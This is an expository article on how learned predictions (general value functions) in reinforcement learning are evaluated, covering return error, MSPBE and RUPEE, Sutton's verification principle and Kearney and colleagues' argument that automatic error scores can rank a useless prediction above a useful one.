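# The limits of human inspection for evaluating learned predictions

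## What a learned prediction is and what it can be checked against

A learned prediction is an AI system's estimate of a future or unobserved quantity, learned from data rather than specified by a programmer. Current uses include laser welding, robot navigation and the control of prosthetic arms (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022, *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*). Developers usually evaluate such predictions by comparing them with what actually happens.

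A robot in a room has a camera and a touch sensor that reads 1 when its hand meets a surface and 0 otherwise. It learns to predict whether it would touch a wall if it reached out. One could test the prediction by making the robot reach out, but the prediction is meant to make reaching unnecessary. For most of the day, the robot is driving or turning with its hand at its side, so its touch readings don't show whether the prediction is correct.

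Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, built a version of this case in the game Minecraft to argue that automatic error scores can rank a useless prediction above a useful one. They saw the failure only when they compared the predictions with the ground truth, the values against which predictions are scored, and they wrote that this kind of inquiry is "not easily automated: it relies on inspection by system designers". They added that they could make the comparison only because their simulated room was so simple. The 2023 journal version keeps the passage unchanged. Kearney and colleagues say only that automation is not easy, and they go on to propose an automatic measure of their own.

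### Stating the prediction exactly

The question "Would the robot touch a wall?" is too vague to score. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced the exact form that the later work uses for such questions, the general value function (GVF). A designer specifies a GVF by making three choices.

The first is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in every situation. For the touch prediction, the policy is to extend the hand. The second is the cumulant, the signal whose future values the prediction adds up. Here it is the touch reading, but it can be any number the system receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives as examples whether a loud bang has just occurred and whether a tree is visible in an image. The third is the discount, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight given to later readings shrinks.

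The return at time *t* is the discounted sum of the cumulant that actually follows:

$$G_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots$$

The GVF is the return one should expect, on average, from a given situation if the system follows the policy from there on. (When the cumulant is a reward, this is the ordinary "value function" of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. Hence "general".)

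For example, suppose the touch sensor reads 0 at steps 0, 1 and 2, 1 at steps 3 and 4, and 0 at every later step, and γ is 0.3. The return from step 0 is 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.027 × 1 = 0.117. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Step | Touch reading now | Return from here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.117 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The return is highest at step 2, when the hand is touching nothing. It is already zero at step 4, while the hand is still on the wall, because contact is about to end. A prediction that matches the return therefore rises and falls before the signal does. The return is not a probability, since it can exceed 1. If contact never ended, it would settle at 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43.

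The same expression, 1/(1 − γ), gives a rough horizon in steps. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, ran a robot at ten steps a second with discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875, which give horizons of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. The discount can also change from step to step. Sutton and colleagues had a robot predict the time left before it hit an obstacle by using a cumulant of 1 on every step and a discount of 1 that dropped to 0 once the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. The return is then the number of steps to the obstacle.

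### How a system learns one

The return lies in the future, so the robot has to predict it from its current sensor readings. A program first turns these readings into a list of numbers called features. A feature might be 1 when a particular distance sensor reads within a particular range and 0 otherwise. The prediction is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own weight, and the robot learns by adjusting the weights. In the robot that Modayil and colleagues used, 53 sensor readings became 6,065 features, of which exactly 457 were nonzero at any moment.

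One could wait for the return to arrive and adjust the weights then. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method for GVFs, does not wait. One step after making an estimate, the system has a new cumulant reading and a new estimate, and together these give a slightly better-informed version of the old one. The gap is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma v_{t+1} - v_t$$

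where *v* is the system's estimate. Suppose that at step 1 in the table the robot estimates 0.2. At step 2 the touch sensor reads 0 and the robot now estimates 1.0. The error is 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.2, or 0.1, so the earlier estimate was too low. The step size, a small positive number, determines how much of that error goes into the weights. With a step size of 0.5 and a single active feature, the weight rises by 0.05, and the robot will estimate 0.25 the next time it sees the same thing. As the estimate at step 2 climbs towards its proper value of 1.3, the estimate at step 1 follows it towards 0.39. (Practical versions also pass part of each error back to features that were active a little earlier, which speeds learning up.)

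The method worked well for Modayil and colleagues, whose robot learned 2,160 predictions at once on a laptop while following the walls of a wooden pen. Most of the improvement came in the first half hour. After two and a half hours, the robot's eight-second prediction for one light sensor rose before it reached the lamp and fell before it left the lamp behind. They could confirm this because they had logged the data, and they needed the sensor's future values to draw the ideal curve for comparison.

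The temporal-difference error does not, however, measure whether a prediction is right, because it compares one estimate with another and both may be wrong. If the robot estimates 0.09 at step 1 and 0.3 at step 2, the error between them is 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.09 = 0, although the correct values are 0.39 and 1.3. Later steps would expose this mistake, because the touch reading eventually arrives and raises the estimates. But when the system uses a prediction, it has little information for checking it. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* points out that a model's faults cannot be detected from its immediate estimates alone, and that they may not be apparent to the human designer either.

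The features also limit how accurate a learned prediction can be, and more learning does not remove this limit. Modayil and colleagues used the logged data to compute the best weights that any algorithm could have found for their features, and even those weights left some error. A robot whose features do not distinguish a wall from an open door cannot learn to predict touch at the doorway, however long it trains.

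### Predictions about what the system is not doing

A prediction is on-policy when it is about the way the system is currently behaving. The wall-following robot made on-policy predictions, because it predicted what its sensors would read as it kept following walls. A prediction about some other way of behaving is off-policy. The touch prediction is off-policy whenever the robot is not reaching out, which is nearly always.

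Off-policy predictions are harder to check, but they are useful because a robot can behave in only one way at a time, and most of what would be worth knowing concerns things it could do but is not doing. Off-policy learning lets it use fragments of experience. If the robot happens to reach out for a step or two and then stops, those steps still carry some information about reaching. Sutton and colleagues had a robot spin at random for 100,000 steps and used that experience to learn eight policies, each of which maximised a different sensor's reading. Learning one of them by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight that way would have taken about 200,000. The saving grows with the number of policies, because the same random spinning could have been used to learn thousands more.

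To find out how good the eight policies were, Sutton and colleagues had to stop the learning and let each policy control the robot for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting positions. Testing all eight once therefore took 60,000 steps. At about a tenth of a second per step, that is 100 minutes, compared with less than three hours for the entire training run. Researchers can often collect the missing outcomes of an off-policy question this way, but each added policy increases the testing time, whereas the learning does not slow down in the same way.

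### Scoring against stored experience

Sutton and colleagues say that the ground truth for a GVF is, strictly, the value function itself: the exact expected return for every action in every situation under the stated policy. They see it as a great attraction that this gives the prediction a definite meaning. A prediction's error is its difference from this function, and they concede that "in practice it is rarely possible to measure this error exactly". An expected return is an average over everything that might follow, but a robot experiences only one of those possibilities.

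The usual substitute is the empirical return error. The system stores a stretch of its experience in a buffer, computes the return that followed each stored moment, and subtracts the prediction it made at that moment. The return is a sum over future readings that has to be cut off at some point, so the error is available only after a delay and omits the later readings. With a discount of 0.3, the first four readings carry 99 per cent of the weight, so the omission hardly matters. The eight-second predictions use a discount of 0.9875, and it takes about 370 readings, or 37 seconds, to reach the same share.

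Even a perfect prediction will show some error on this measure. Suppose the robot faces a door that is open half the time, and its camera images look the same whether the door is open or shut. The return is zero on some visits and well above zero on others, so the correct prediction, which lies in between, matches neither. Averaging over many visits reduces this noise.

The other weakness is coverage, which more visits to the same places do not improve. The buffer contains only situations the system has met. A robot that has spent the afternoon in the middle of the room has thousands of stored moments with nothing to touch and perhaps none from the corners, so its score will measure how well it predicts touch in the middle of the room. In a small enough world, a long buffer fixes this because the system eventually goes everywhere. A physical robot with a camera has far too many possible situations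 for that. Kearney and colleagues call this uneven coverage gerrymandering, because the measure counts some parts of the world and excludes others, although nobody chose which.

Off-policy predictions are even harder to check. If the buffer records driving, its returns are for driving, so subtracting them from a prediction about reaching does not give that prediction's error. To handle this case, White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, devised RUPEE, a running estimate of learning progress that does not need the true return.

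### Three things that go by the name of evaluation

To score a prediction's error, a program subtracts the prediction from the return, or from a substitute for the return, and averages the differences. It can do this continuously for thousands of predictions, and the resulting scores make any two of them comparable.

In inspection, a person compares the predictions with the ground truth moment by moment and judges whether they serve their purpose. In the touch case, the prediction is meant to reveal a wall before contact. An output that rises only once the hand is on the wall fails at this, whatever its average error, because the touch sensor already reports the contact. To recognize this failure, a person needs access to the ground truth and must also know the prediction's purpose. Because of this second requirement, Kearney and colleagues refer to system designers, who built the system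 and know what each prediction is meant to do. An error score computed from the policy, cumulant and discount cannot take the purpose into account, because none of the three specifies it.

A designer can also measure how a prediction affects performance on a task, for instance by checking whether the robot collects more reward with the prediction than without it. This requires no ground truth for the prediction and no human inspection of curves. But it does require a task, and the result holds only for that task, which is a problem when general predictions are meant to be useful for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Kearney and colleagues name accuracy and reward on the main task as the two usual measures of what a system knows. Either measure can be good for a prediction that a designer would reject after looking at it. The error may be small because the robot rarely met a wall, and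 the reward may be high because the task never required the robot to avoid one.

The same problem applies to learned predictions other than GVFs. A language model that forecasts elections is scored on elections that have already taken place. A world model, which learns to predict what an environment will do next, usually given an action, is scored on recordings of past actions. In both cases, a low average error doesn't show how well the model predicts outside the record, or whether its forecasts are useful to the person or program relying on them. Kearney and colleagues write that the problem extends to "all discussions of modelling in machine learning", but their experiments involve only GVFs, so the wider claim rests on their argument rather than on those results.

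## The case for letting the system check its own predictions

In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton argued that people should not be the ones checking a system's knowledge. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who later led the work on Horde, made this argument almost two decades before Kearney and colleagues wrote about inspection by system designers. He wrote that if people have to find and correct the errors in a system's knowledge, the system will stay brittle and "limited in size to what people can monitor and understand themselves".

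Early chess programmers wrote rules for which kind of move to make in each kind of position, but there were too many kinds of position, and the rules interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. The programs needed constant repair and eventually lost out to programs that search. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, scored each possible move by looking ahead to the positions it could lead to, so its programmers didn't have to specify which moves were good.

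Sutton generalised this into what he called the verification principle, under which a system can acquire knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without help. A system may satisfy this principle only in part. Deep Blue could verify its choice of move, but it could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a formula that people had tuned and it never assessed. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring formula. Hardly any planning program could verify its assumptions about what its actions would lead to. In chess, a programmer can enter these assumptions correctly by hand. Sutton's examples from outside chess were whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there, and how long the drive to work will take. Such assumptions are predictions, and he thought they might be most of a planning system's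 knowledge.

Sutton's main target was the hand-maintained database. The best known was Doug Lenat's CYC, a project to write down a vast amount of general knowledge in a form computers could use. In a note written one day earlier, Sutton (2001) observed that such projects are designed to be maintained by people. People enter statements such as "a canary is a kind of bird", organise them and try to keep them correct, and a major difficulty is getting these people to use words with the same meaning. The database can contain the statement that birds have wings, but it cannot check whether they do. Sutton conceded in a companion essay that it was hard to see how a machine could maintain its own knowledge, and easier for people to fix it themselves.

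A robot can have a camera and wheels and still need people to correct its predictions. Robots of the time used visual routines to recognize doorways and planned their routes accordingly. If such a robot classified something as a doorway and then could not pass through it, the failure did not change how it recognized doorways afterwards unless a person stepped in. A visual chair detector has the same weakness, because people have to say which of the detected objects really were chairs. But if the robot also has a routine for trying to sit and a way of measuring whether it succeeded, it can test the detector by trying to sit on the objects it detects, and improve the detector without anyone's help.

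Sutton did not think it was easy for a system to check its own predictions. The claim that the lunchroom is one floor down takes only a few words to state, but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and coping with a closed stairway, as well as a separate test for whether it has arrived. Someone has to supply that test, just as someone has to decide that sitting is the right test for a chair. A low wall will also pass the chair test. Sutton seems to accept this, since he describes the result as a recognizer of "sittable" things and allows that a system's concepts may differ from other people's. People then have to choose one test instead of judging every chair, but they still need to know what the concept is for to make that choice.

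### Predictions about a system's own sensors

A prediction about a future sensor reading avoids most of this trouble, because the system can observe the outcome without human help. If a robot predicts that its light sensor will read high within two seconds, it can check by waiting two seconds. The GVF extends the idea to any signal and any way of behaving. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes knowledge in this form as "verifiable by the agent, without human intervention", and treats this as essential if the amount of knowledge is to grow. White repeats the claim in his thesis, saying that predictive knowledge can potentially scale with the available data and computing power.

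Sutton and colleagues built Horde on this basis, as a large collection of independent learners that each answer one question. One learner predicted how many time steps a wheel would need to stop. The robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, first on carpet, then suspended in the air, and later on a wooden floor. Each change altered the stopping time, and the prediction adjusted to match without anyone telling the robot about the floor. A stopping time stored in a hand-maintained database would have stayed wrong until someone edited it.

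That was a single prediction, however. Sutton and colleagues reported running thousands of learners in real time on laptops, but they measured accuracy only in small experiments, each with its own features and settings. The evidence on scale came from the "nexting" study by Modayil and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in 2014. Nexting is a psychologist's word for continually predicting what will happen next. The study's 2,160 predictions covered 53 sensors and 487 randomly chosen features, each at four time scales. A laptop updated all of them ten times a second, using 55 of the 100 milliseconds available each time. This comes to 21,600 updates a second, more than a hundred times what a person could keep up with, and each update uses a new reading to correct an earlier estimate.

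The predictions were also accurate, at least relative to what their features allowed. For the eight-second light prediction, the gap between the learned weights and the best possible weights had almost vanished by the end of the run, even though the predictions temporarily became poor when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors. Modayil and colleagues used one set of features and one set of learning parameters for all the predictions. They examined curves closely only for the light prediction and relied on error scores for a sample of the rest.

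All these nexting predictions were on-policy, so the robot's sensor data provided the correct value for each one. This isn't true of off-policy predictions, which White and colleagues studied next.

### Five policies and the cost of testing them

White and colleagues put the same kind of robot in a pen two metres square and gave it five actions: forward, reverse, rotate clockwise, rotate counter-clockwise and stop. Every tenth of a second, it repeated its last action or picked one at random, with equal probability. Meanwhile, it learned predictions for five policies, each of which takes one of these actions forever. It learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five policies and three discounts (0, 0.5 and 0.8). The longest had a horizon of about half a second.

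White and colleagues tested the predictions by pausing learning every five seconds, on average, and having the robot follow one of the five policies for five seconds. A program compared the prediction made at the start of each test excursion with the return that followed, cut off after about 50 readings. The robot then took two seconds to drive back to the middle of the pen and resumed its random behaviour. It ran for 7.3 hours and collected 261,681 samples, half of them on test excursions.

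The score was the average squared error divided by the variance of the returns:

$$\text{normalised return error} = \frac{\text{average of } (\text{prediction} - \text{return})^2}{\text{variance of the return}}$$

A score of 0 means that the predictions match the returns exactly. Always predicting the average return would score 1, because it captures none of the variation. The average over all 795 predictions ended below 1, and White and colleagues concluded that the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation. None of the predictions diverged (no weights grew without limit), although this had happened in earlier runs with larger step sizes. Some individual curves went up and down because the test situations did not always match those in which the robot had been learning.

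The tests could confirm that the robot was able to learn off-policy, but White and colleagues thought that they "preclude further scaling". In each test, the robot has to follow a policy long enough to collect most of the return, and it has to repeat this to get a reliable average. Frequent tests slow learning down, while infrequent ones leave the score out of date. Longer horizons make these problems worse. For a discount of 0.95, which corresponds to a prediction about two seconds ahead, they estimated that an accurate evaluation would take more than 30 seconds. Testing a thousand such policies once each would take over eight hours.

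### An error score that needs no test

They therefore looked for a score that the robot could compute from its ordinary experience. The one they chose rests on a property of correct predictions. If a prediction is correct, it equals the next reading of the cumulant plus the discounted value of the next prediction, on average over what happens under the policy. Write *v* for the predictions in all situations, and *Tv* for what one gets by replacing each prediction with that average:

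$$(Tv)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,C_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

Here *s* is the current situation and π is the policy. A correct prediction satisfies *v* = *Tv*, and the difference between the two sides is the Bellman error.

Usually no choice of weights can make this difference zero everywhere, because the features cannot express *Tv*. If the features are the same in two situations, the robot has to give the same prediction in both, whatever *Tv* is. The projected Bellman error leaves out the part of the mismatch that the features cannot express. It first replaces *Tv* with the closest function that the features can express, an operation written Π, and only then compares:

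$$\text{MSPBE} = \lVert v - \Pi T v \rVert_D^2$$

MSPBE stands for mean squared projected Bellman error. The subscript *D* means that each situation counts in proportion to how often the robot visits it.

This definition refers to every situation the robot could be in, so the robot cannot compute it directly. However, White and colleagues used an equivalent form that contains only averages over experience:

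$$\text{MSPBE} = \mathbb{E}[\delta\phi]^\top \; \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]^{-1} \; \mathbb{E}[\delta\phi]$$

In this formula, φ is the list of features and δ is the temporal-difference error. The term 𝔼[δφ] has one entry for each feature. If the predictions tend to be too low whenever a feature is active, its entry is positive, and raising its weight will help. The matrix in the middle accounts for how often features are active and how much they overlap. When every entry is zero, the errors have no pattern left that changing the weights could remove, and the score is zero.

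In the off-policy case, the program multiplies each step's update by the probability of the action under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the robot's actual behaviour. If the policy is to always drive forward and the robot drives forward a fifth of the time, a forward step counts five times and any other step doesn't count.

The score takes almost no computation. GTD(λ), the learning algorithm that White and colleagues used, already maintains a second list of weights that approximates the last two factors of the formula. The program only needs to keep a running average of δφ and multiply it by this list. White and colleagues also tried a less demanding version, which stores a single running number for each prediction.

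RUPEE, from White's thesis, is a refined version of the same estimate. In the form that Kearney and colleagues use,

$$\text{RUPEE} = \sqrt{\left|\, h^\top\, \overline{\delta e}\, \right|}$$

where *h* is the second list of weights and *e* is a fading record of recently active features. The bar marks a running average, which the program updates at every step:

$$\tau \leftarrow (1-\beta_0)\tau + \beta_0, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \frac{\beta_0}{\tau}, \qquad \overline{\delta e} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\overline{\delta e} + \beta\,\delta e$$

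The constant β₀ sets how quickly old values lose weight in the average. Because τ starts at zero, β equals 1 on the first step and then declines towards β₀, so the arbitrary starting value has no influence.

### How White and colleagues validated the estimates

White and colleagues began with a simulated chain of seven states, small enough for them to compute the projected error exactly. Each episode started in the middle, and the only reward was 1 for leaving at the right-hand end. The prediction was about a policy that moved right 95 per cent of the time, while the simulated system actually moved right 20 per cent of the time. Averaged over 100 runs, both versions of the estimate closely matched the true projected error in shape and size. After 1,000 episodes, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and the estimates reacted much as the true error did.

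The researchers could not compute the true projected error on the robot, so they compared their estimates of it with the return error measured on test excursions. The robot learned 265 predictions (53 sensors and five policies, with a discount of 0.8) for six hours, and after 40,000 steps the researchers set all the learned weights to zero. Averaged over the 265 predictions, the estimated projected error and the return error had curves of the same shape. Both responded to the reset, though the projected error took longer to settle. The version of the estimate that needed less computation did about as well as the full version.

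The chain experiment is good evidence that the estimates measure the projected error, but the robot experiment is weaker evidence that the projected error measures accuracy. All 265 predictions started untrained, improved, simultaneously lost what they had learned, and improved again, so one would expect almost any measure of learning to move with the return error. The averages do not show whether the prediction with the lower projected error is the more accurate of any given two. Early estimates can also mislead. Both began at zero, the best possible score, before the robot had learned anything, because the second list of weights also starts at zero and needs time to adapt.

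Without the excursions, the robot could learn at every step. White and colleagues generated 1,000 random policies and asked one question about each, with discounts of up to 0.95. A desktop computer updated all the predictions in 85 milliseconds, within the 100 milliseconds available, and the estimated error fell over seven hours of experience. No one ran the policies to check the predictions. White and colleagues said there were too many policies to test, and they inferred the predictions' accuracy from the earlier match between the two curves.

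### What a projected error of zero leaves out

Suppose a touch sensor reads 1 on 10 per cent of steps and 0 on the others, and the robot has to predict the next reading, so that the discount is 0. The robot has only one feature, which is always 1. Its prediction is therefore the same number, *w*, at every step. The temporal-difference error is the next reading minus *w*, which averages 0.1 − *w*, and the projected error works out as

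$$\text{MSPBE} = (0.1 - w)^2$$

Learning takes *w* to 0.1, where the projected error is zero. But the robot still predicts 0.1 before every touch and 0.1 before every non-touch, and its mean squared error is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.1)^2 + 0.9 \times (0 - 0.1)^2 = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09$$

Suppose a second robot has one feature that is active exactly when the next reading will be 1, and another that is active the rest of the time. The robot has not quite finished learning, and predicts 0.8 before a touch and 0 otherwise.

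| Prediction | Projected error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 before a touch, 0 otherwise | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The projected error is lower for the constant prediction, although that prediction's mean squared error is more than twenty times as large. RUPEE estimates the same quantity, so it has the same flaw. In the Minecraft experiment of Kearney and colleagues, it ranked a model with a single constant feature first.

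The test excursions would have exposed the constant prediction. The variance of this touch signal is also 0.09, so the normalised return error is 0.09/0.09 = 1, which means the prediction has captured none of the variation. Modayil and colleagues included such a case for contrast, plotting the error of a learner whose only feature was always 1. They could see that it did far worse than the other learners because they were scoring against actual returns.

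White and colleagues knew about this difference and thought it favoured their measure. They pointed out that the projected error can converge to zero, while the return error generally cannot. They also acknowledged that the return error gives some indication of how good the features are, information that the projected error discards.

The measure can still track learning when the features stay the same. In the touch example, the mean squared error of any constant prediction is its projected error plus 0.09, so a prediction of 0.3 has a projected error of 0.04 and a mean squared error of 0.13. A falling projected error therefore means rising accuracy in this example. White offered RUPEE as a measure of learning progress, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not imply prediction accuracy". The problem arises when someone uses it to choose between predictions with different features.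 A self-checking system would have to make that choice, because its features limit what it can learn to predict. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) still described the confident comparison of such estimates as an "open problem", and proposed an algorithm that, with high probability, closely estimates how far a prediction is from the true value function.

Sutton's doorway example shows a limit of the verification principle. A robot whose features cannot distinguish an open doorway from a painted one registers an error each time it drives into the painted one, and an error in the opposite direction each time it passes through a real one. Once learning has finished, these errors cancel and the projected error is zero. The robot has then verified that it cannot do better with the features it has, but not that it can recognize a doorway.

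### Generative systems and checkable rewards

Language models complicate the 2001 argument. They contain far more knowledge than any group of people could monitor, and they acquired most of it by imitating text, without testing it against anything. A system can evidently acquire a great deal of knowledge without verifying it, though that knowledge may still be unreliable.

Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 talk, covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argued that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. Ordinary generative AI produces plenty of variations but doesn't evaluate them when it runs, so a good new idea is lost among the bad ones. He granted that such systems are useful for summaries and other work where novelty isn't the aim. He also exempted several systems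 that have an evaluation step, among them the Go program AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Moves in Go can be evaluated by whether they raise the chance of winning, and programs by whether they pass their tests.

Developers now build evaluation into the training of language models as well. In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the result adjusts the model's weights. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that verifiability best predicts what such training can achieve (quoted in Willison, 2025). A network can practise a verifiable task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive a reward for each. This supplies part of what Sutton found missing. However, the model still depends on someone else's checker, such as software tests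 or a list of correct answers, and the checker covers only the tasks for which someone has provided one.

Answers to many questions are hard to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone with the answer key can check an answer to a competition problem, but some claims take far longer to verify than to make. His example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which can be proposed in a sentence, though it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population. The outcome would settle a prediction about the diet, just as it would a prediction about a sensor reading, but people would have to follow the diet for years first.

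## The case that error scores miss failures only a designer can see

RUPEE lets a system score thousands of off-policy predictions without a person or test excursions. Kearney and colleagues also want systems that decide for themselves what to predict, which requires telling good predictions from bad ones. But they argue that neither RUPEE nor the empirical return error is a reliable way to do this.

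Kearney, Koop and Pilarski saw the dependence on inspection by designers as a problem. "We cannot depend on the domain knowledge of system designers," they wrote in *What is a Good Prediction?* (2020), the first version of their preprint. They also wrote there that inspection "cannot be automated" and "cannot scale". In the later version they dropped the remark about scale and softened the other claim to "not easily automated", which is easier to defend.

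### A square pulse

Kearney and colleagues' simplest example is a signal that jumps from 0 to 1, stays there for a while and drops back to 0, as a touch reading does when a hand meets a wall and then leaves it. They plotted two estimates of the signal's return for a discount of 0.3. The first, a tracking estimate, repeats the latest reading. The second rises and falls ahead of the signal but doesn't match the return exactly. The tracking estimate had the lower total error.

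The numbers below illustrate the same case but do not come from the paper. The signal lasts 100 steps, and the sensor reads 1 from step 41 to step 60. Multiplying the return by 0.7 (1 − γ) puts it on the same scale as the sensor, so that it levels off at 1 during a long contact. The on-time estimate has exactly the right shape but is 0.2 too high at every step.

| Step | Reading now | Scaled return | Tracking estimate | On-time estimate |
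|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 39 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 41 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 59 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 61 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.20 |

The tracking estimate is wrong only around the two edges of the pulse. At each edge its squared errors are 1, 0.09, 0.0081 and so on, which add up to about 1.1, so its total squared error is about 2.2. The on-time estimate has a squared error of 0.04 at each of the 100 steps, for a total of 4.0. A program that keeps the prediction with the lower error will therefore keep the tracking estimate.

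The tracking estimate is the wrong choice for a robot that has to stop before it hits a wall. At step 40, the last moment a warning could help, it is still 0, while the on-time estimate has already risen from 0.2 to 1.2. A program that uses the on-time estimate can also correct its error by subtracting 0.2. No processing can produce a warning from the tracking estimate, which is no more useful here than the touch reading itself.

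The ranking depends on how often the signal changes and how long the tracking estimate's delay is. With two such pulses in 100 steps, the tracking estimate's error doubles to 4.4, and the on-time estimate has the lower score. With one pulse in 1,000 steps, the tracking estimate's total error is 2.2 and the on-time estimate's is 40. Long quiet stretches therefore favour the tracking estimate, which is awkward because collisions and faults are usually rare. If the tracking estimate were one step later, its error would be 4.2 and it would narrowly lose.

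Longer horizons have the opposite effect. Each abrupt change adds 1/(1 − γ²) to the tracking estimate's error, as long as the signal stays constant for much longer than the horizon between changes. For a discount of 0.95 this is about 10, so the tracking estimate scores better only if the signal changes less often than about once every 250 steps.

A perfect prediction would have an error of 0 and always rank first. Error scores can misrank imperfect predictions only against each other, but those are usually the only ones available, because the features limit what a system can learn.

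### The elbow of a robot arm

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) had already found the same pattern in predictions learned from real data, a recording of a person controlling a robotic arm during a manipulation task. The cumulant was the angle of the elbow motor, and the discount of 0.99 corresponded to roughly 2.5 seconds of arm movement. The researchers learned two predictions with the same temporal-difference method and the same step size of 0.033, changing only the features.

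One prediction rose before the elbow angle rose and fell before it fell. The other followed the angle but had the lower return error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. Kearney and Pilarski describe these predictions as typical of those engineers use to control bionic limbs.

They presented the case as a problem about knowledge. On a common philosophical account, knowledge must be both true and justified, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify. They counted a prediction as true if it matched the return, and asked whether a good record of accuracy could also justify it. Their difficulty was that any record covers a particular period and set of situations, and nothing in the world determines which set is the right one to use.

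They compared this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver sees a real barn and correctly believes it is a barn, without knowing that the other "barns" in the area are only painted fronts. The driver's way of recognizing barns looks reliable if one considers only this barn, but not if one considers the whole area. Likewise, a prediction's reliability depends on which situations one considers.

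The arm example is better evidence than the pulse example because nobody drew the two predictions by hand and the score was the return error itself, but it covers only one joint in one recording. At a horizon of 2.5 seconds, the tracking prediction should do badly around any sudden movement. Its lower error therefore suggests that the elbow moved gradually or that the anticipating prediction was far off in level. The anticipating prediction's only visible advantage was its timing.

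### Touch in Minecraft

The pulse and elbow-angle predictions are on-policy, so their returns can be computed from a stored record. The touch prediction is off-policy, so Kearney and colleagues scored it with RUPEE.

The experiment took place in a square pen in Minecraft, 30 blocks by 30 and two blocks high. Each wall had a silver column in the middle and a base of its own colour. At every step the system received a bit that recorded whether it was touching something and an image of 320 by 480 pixels, of which it used only 100 randomly chosen pixels.

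The system learned three predictions. The first, touch, is the prediction from the earlier example. The other two, touch-left and touch-right, are higher-order predictions that use the output of touch as their cumulant. They predict what that output would be if the system turned left or right. The design simplifies a thought experiment by Mark Ring, in which a system builds a sense of space by stacking predictions of this kind.

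Two versions of this network were trained to predict the same things. In one, the touch prediction used the 100 pixels and the touch bit as inputs, encoded with tile coding, a standard method that divides each input's range into overlapping intervals and has one feature for each interval. In the other, the touch prediction had a single feature that was always 1. Touch-left and touch-right had the full set of inputs in both versions, so any difference between the versions came from the underlying touch prediction.

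A model with one constant feature cannot distinguish a wall from open space, but its output can still change because learning keeps changing its only weight. Suppose the discount is 0 and the step size is 0.5, so the weight moves halfway towards each reading. If the weight starts at 0, three readings of 1 raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Three readings of 0 then lower it to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11. The output has become a tracking estimate that follows the touch sensor with a delay.

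Kearney and colleagues ran each version for 250,000 steps in 30 independent trials and tracked its cumulative RUPEE. The constant-feature touch prediction accumulated less error than the tile-coded one throughout. For touch-left and touch-right, the predictions built on the constant-feature estimate had slightly higher RUPEE, but both versions accumulated error at about the same rate. Someone who saw only these scores would have kept the constant feature and seen little sign of trouble in the predictions that depended on it.

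They then took five examples from each trial in which the system approached a wall and turned left, and averaged the predictions over all 150. Away from the corners of the pen, it is easy to say what the correct predictions should do:

| Moment | Touch | Touch-right | Touch-left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall still out of reach | low | low | low |
| Facing the wall | high | low | low |
| After the left turn | low | high | low |

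The tile-coded touch prediction rose before the system touched the wall, whereas the constant-feature one rose only once the system was touching it. The errors were worse in the predictions that learned from the constant-feature one. Touch-right indicated a wall on the right before the system had turned at all, and touch-left indicated a wall on the left while the system was turning away from the only wall nearby. The versions built on the tile-coded prediction came closer to the ground truth, and Kearney and colleagues concluded that the poor touch prediction had made the others impossible to learn.

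RUPEE probably missed this failure because it scores a prediction against the prediction's own cumulant. If touch-right's target is the tracking estimate, it can learn to predict that estimate fairly well and still be wrong about walls.

### Four claims and how well they hold up

The argument that Kearney and colleagues draw from these examples comes to four claims:

1. An automatic error score can rank a useless prediction above a useful one.
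2. To recognize that the ranking is wrong, one has to know what the prediction is for.
3. System designers know this, and the scoring program doesn't.
4. One also has to compare the predictions with ground truth, which is available only in simple settings.

If all four are true, evaluation depends on inspection by designers, and in complicated settings even the designers can't do it.

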